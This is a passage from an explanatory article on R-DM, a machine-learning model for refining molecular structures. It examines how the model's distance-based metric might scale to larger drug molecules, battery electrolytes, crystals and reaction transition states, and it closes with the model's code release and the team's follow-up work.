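Most drugs are larger than any molecule in the tests. Aspirin, a small drug, has 13 atoms other than hydrogen, and the cancer drug imatinib has 37. Woo and colleagues say the method isn't inherently restricted by molecular size. This is true of the mathematics, because the formula for q-coordinates works for any pair of atoms and the network describes each atom by its surroundings. But the team reports no test of whether R-DM would be as accurate on larger molecules.

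Such a test wouldn't have needed any new quantum-chemical calculations. GEOM, the source of the GEOM-QM9 structures, also has conformers for more than 300,000 other molecules, most of them drug-like and all relaxed with GFN2-xTB. The team could have trained R-DM on some of these and measured its RMSD on others.

The metric also takes more computation for larger molecules. An 18-atom molecule has 153 pairs of atoms, a 50-atom molecule has 1,225, and imatinib, with 68 atoms including hydrogen, has 2,278. The simplest way to convert changes in q-coordinates into movements of atoms is to invert a matrix with three rows and three columns per atom. The computation needed for this grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a 50-atom molecule needs 21 times as much as an 18-atom one.

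On QM9, 128 steps took 0.55 seconds per molecule with R-DM and 0.32 seconds with E-DM, which doesn't use the metric. If the metric accounts for the 0.23-second difference, that time would grow to about 5 seconds for a 50-atom molecule. The network's time would grow about eightfold, to 2.6 seconds, if it processed every pair of atoms. A DFT optimisation of a molecule that size can take hours, so R-DM would still add little to the total time.

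However, the metric may not include every pair of atoms, because Woo and colleagues define one q-coordinate for each "edge" between two atoms but don't specify which atoms have edges. Leaving out distant pairs would make little difference, because two carbon atoms 6 Å apart have about a 20,000th of the weight of a bonded pair.

Computing time would be a bigger obstacle for a protein with thousands of atoms. Barone (2026), in *Continuous perception and adaptive metrics for scalable structure refinement*, explains that it can grow in proportion to the protein's size only if the program avoids large matrices that link all the atoms. With a fast force field, converting between coordinates can take longer than calculating the energy. R-DM could have the same problem because its network is also fast.

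Barone's program builds its coordinates from small groups of neighbouring atoms, using dihedral angles and out-of-plane bends as well as distances. R-DM's metric uses only distances, which makes it weak for flat groups. Coordinates like Barone's could correct this weakness and make the metric faster for large molecules. Woo and colleagues suggest improving the q-coordinates or the metric, but don't propose a specific replacement.

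Drugs also tend to be more flexible than QM9 molecules. A rotatable single bond typically has about three stable positions, so seven such bonds allow up to 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. A chemist would need other software to search these combinations and rank the results, but R-DM could refine all 2,187 in about four and a half hours by the estimate above, or roughly half an hour with 16 steps.

Rotation errors also change the shape of a long molecule more than a short one. If a methyl group is turned 15 degrees too far, its hydrogens move by about 0.27 Å. With the same error, an atom 5 Å from the axis moves 1.3 Å.

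Suitable training data exist for molecules of this size. *Scalable Low-Energy Molecular Conformer Generation with Quantum Mechanical Accuracy* (2025) introduces ChEMBL3D, a collection of over 250 million structures of 1.8 million drug-like compounds. The structures were optimised with AIMNet2, a machine-learned force field. R-DM could train on such a collection, but it would then reproduce AIMNet2's minima, which a chemist could get from AIMNet2 directly.

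Extending QM9 to larger molecules with the same DFT method wouldn't be a good alternative, because plain B3LYP doesn't reliably predict how flexible molecules fold.

Many drugs are also electrically charged in the body. Ibuprofen, for example, loses a hydrogen ion in the blood. R-DM was trained on isolated molecules, but a drug at its target is surrounded by protein and water and may bend into a shape it wouldn't adopt alone. R-DM doesn't predict where a drug binds or how strongly. Its most realistic use in drug design is preparing structures of candidate molecules for other calculations.

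### Batteries and catalysts

Some battery molecules are small enough for R-DM. Ethylene carbonate, a common solvent in lithium-ion batteries, has three carbon atoms, three oxygens and four hydrogens, so the current model could plausibly refine its structure. But in a working battery, ethylene carbonate molecules surround lithium ions and can break down at an electrode after gaining an electron.

R-DM's training data contains no lithium, and its metric may not suit lithium. Lithium and oxygen have covalent radii of 1.28 and 0.66 Å, and the two atoms are typically about 1.95 Å apart in an electrolyte. At that distance, the metric's formula gives the pair about 60% of the weight of a carbon–carbon single bond, although a lithium ion's contact with a solvent molecule is much easier to stretch than that bond.

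Adding an electron changes a molecule's equilibrium structure but not its elements. A version of R-DM without the bond graph would receive the same input for the charged and neutral molecules, so it couldn't distinguish them. The standard version also receives each atom's formal charge and could learn the difference from suitable data. Neither version receives the number of unpaired electrons, which affects the structures of many metal compounds used as catalysts.

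Electrodes and many industrial catalysts are solids, often crystals in which a box of atoms, the unit cell, repeats in every direction. R-DM has no unit cell, because it represents a molecule as a finite list of atoms. A 2026 model for molecular crystals, CG-OMatG, gives an idea of what adding one would involve. Egg, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Flow Models with Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Crystal Structure Prediction*, treat each molecule as a rigid body and predict its position and orientation together with the unit cell. Their model works in the curved space

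$$\mathcal{M} = \text{SO}(3) \times \text{Sym}_3^+ \times \left(\mathbb{T}^3 \times \text{SO}(3)\right)^n$$

where *n* is the number of molecules in the cell. The first two terms give the cell's orientation, using three numbers, and its size and shape, using six. The term in brackets gives each molecule's position, which repeats from cell to cell, and its orientation, using three numbers for each. A cell with four molecules therefore needs 33 numbers, however many atoms the molecules have.

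The curved space prevents the cell from collapsing. If a model turned a cell by 180 degrees by moving its edges in straight lines, two of the edges would shrink to zero length halfway through, and the cell would have no volume. CG-OMatG follows geodesics that keep the volume above zero, much as R-DM's geodesics preserve the bond lengths of a rotating methyl group.

However, CG-OMatG's metric describes only the geometry of rotations, positions and cells, whereas R-DM's is meant to follow energy. Egg and colleagues use energy in a separate training stage, where reinforcement learning rewards the model for producing low-energy crystals. They also needed crystal datasets for training and leave flexible molecules to future work.

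CG-OMatG needs the shape of each molecule in advance. R-DM could supply this for fairly rigid molecules, which would be much easier than extending R-DM to crystals. But this approach wouldn't help with metal catalysts, and a model of catalysis would also have to handle reactions.

### Reactions and chemical accidents

R-DM is trained only on equilibrium structures, but chemists studying a reaction also need an accurate structure for the transition state, because its energy largely determines how fast the reaction happens.

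R-DM's metric is nevertheless a promising basis for work on reactions, because Zhu, Thompson and Martínez devised it to estimate reaction paths. Other researchers still use their method for this. *Drift-React* (2026), for example, uses it as a training-free baseline for a new path generator.

The metric also gives longer bonds less weight. A partly formed carbon–carbon bond 2.2 Å long has less than a quarter of the weight of a normal single bond, so R-DM's noise would disturb it more than the ordinary bonds around it. R-DM works almost as well without a bond graph, which would help when bonds are breaking and forming.

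The metric can't represent the shape of the energy surface around a transition state, though. *Curvature-Aware Flow Matching for Molecular Structure Generation* (Darouich, Geisler and colleagues, 2026) points out that forces vanish at both conformers and transition states, so only the surface's curvature distinguishes them. Energy falls along one direction from a transition state, but distance from a structure can only increase as the atoms move away, so R-DM would learn an energy minimum there too.

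A denoising model can still learn to find transition states by training on them, as the KAIST group's TSDiff does. But along the reaction path, the model would move atoms towards the transition state, while physical forces push them away from it. R-DM's developers expect its accuracy to come partly from moving atoms much as physical forces would, and that reasoning wouldn't apply along this path.

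Darouich and colleagues use curvature to train their own model, CurvFM. A separate network predicts the Hessian, the matrix of the molecule's spring constants, for both the generated structure and the reference, and training penalises the difference between the two Hessians. This penalty reduced the median deviation in the maximum force by 63% on GEOM-QM9 and increased the share of valid transition states by up to 10% across three reaction datasets. Overall geometric accuracy stayed the same, which supports the R-DM team's argument that RMSD misses errors that matter physically.

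CurvFM's approach could also account for bond types and the stiffness of flat groups, which R-DM's formula misses. Its accuracy would depend on how well the separate network predicts them.

R-DM would also have less data to train on for reactions. Transition1x, the dataset *ReCurveflow* (2026) uses for training, covers 10,073 organic reactions, about a tenth as many as the QM9 molecules in R-DM's training set. Each reaction includes the starting materials, transition state, products and a series of structures along the path. *ReCurveflow* learns curved paths from these intermediate structures, while R-DM's metric could provide curves without them.

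R-DM would also need another source of starting structures, because MMFF can't describe a bond that is breaking. The highest point on one of Zhu and colleagues' geodesics might work as a starting structure if the chemist already knew the products. DFT would probably still have to optimise the structure that R-DM produced. In *Reaction-Transformation-Aware Flow Matching for Generalizable Transition State Generation* (2026), a quantum-chemical program optimises the transition states that the AI model generates.

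To predict what happens in a chemical accident, a chemist has to identify the substances involved, work out how they could react with each other, and estimate the speed of each reaction under the conditions of the accident. The speed depends exponentially on the height of the energy barrier, and R-DM doesn't output energies. It could at most refine some of the structures used in the study, such as transition states.

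KAIST probably included accidents in its list of uses because the team received money from a chemical-accident programme. The paper acknowledges a grant from the Korea Environmental Industry and Technology Institute to all four team members, and further grants from the science ministry to two of them. None of the published tests involves a reaction.

### Code and follow-up work

R-DM's code is on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify or sell it. The team also archived a copy on Zenodo, a public repository for research data and software. QM9 and its MMFF starting structures are public too, so other researchers could repeat the main test or retrain the model on different molecules.

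Nobody else appears to have published a replication of the results or an application of R-DM to a drug, battery or catalyst, although *Generative Pseudo-Force Fields for Molecular Generation* cites R-DM as a precedent.

In the paper's first version, Woo and colleagues wrote that R-DM couldn't work on its own because it needed a suitable starting structure, and that they would try to reduce this limitation. Jeheon Woo has since worked on predicting electron densities. Woo Youn Kim leads a KAIST consortium that released K-Fold, an AI model for drug discovery, in August 2026. According to Financial News' *Design a New Drug for Me* (2026), K-Fold predicts the structures of proteins and how drug candidates bind to them. The article doesn't mention R-DM.
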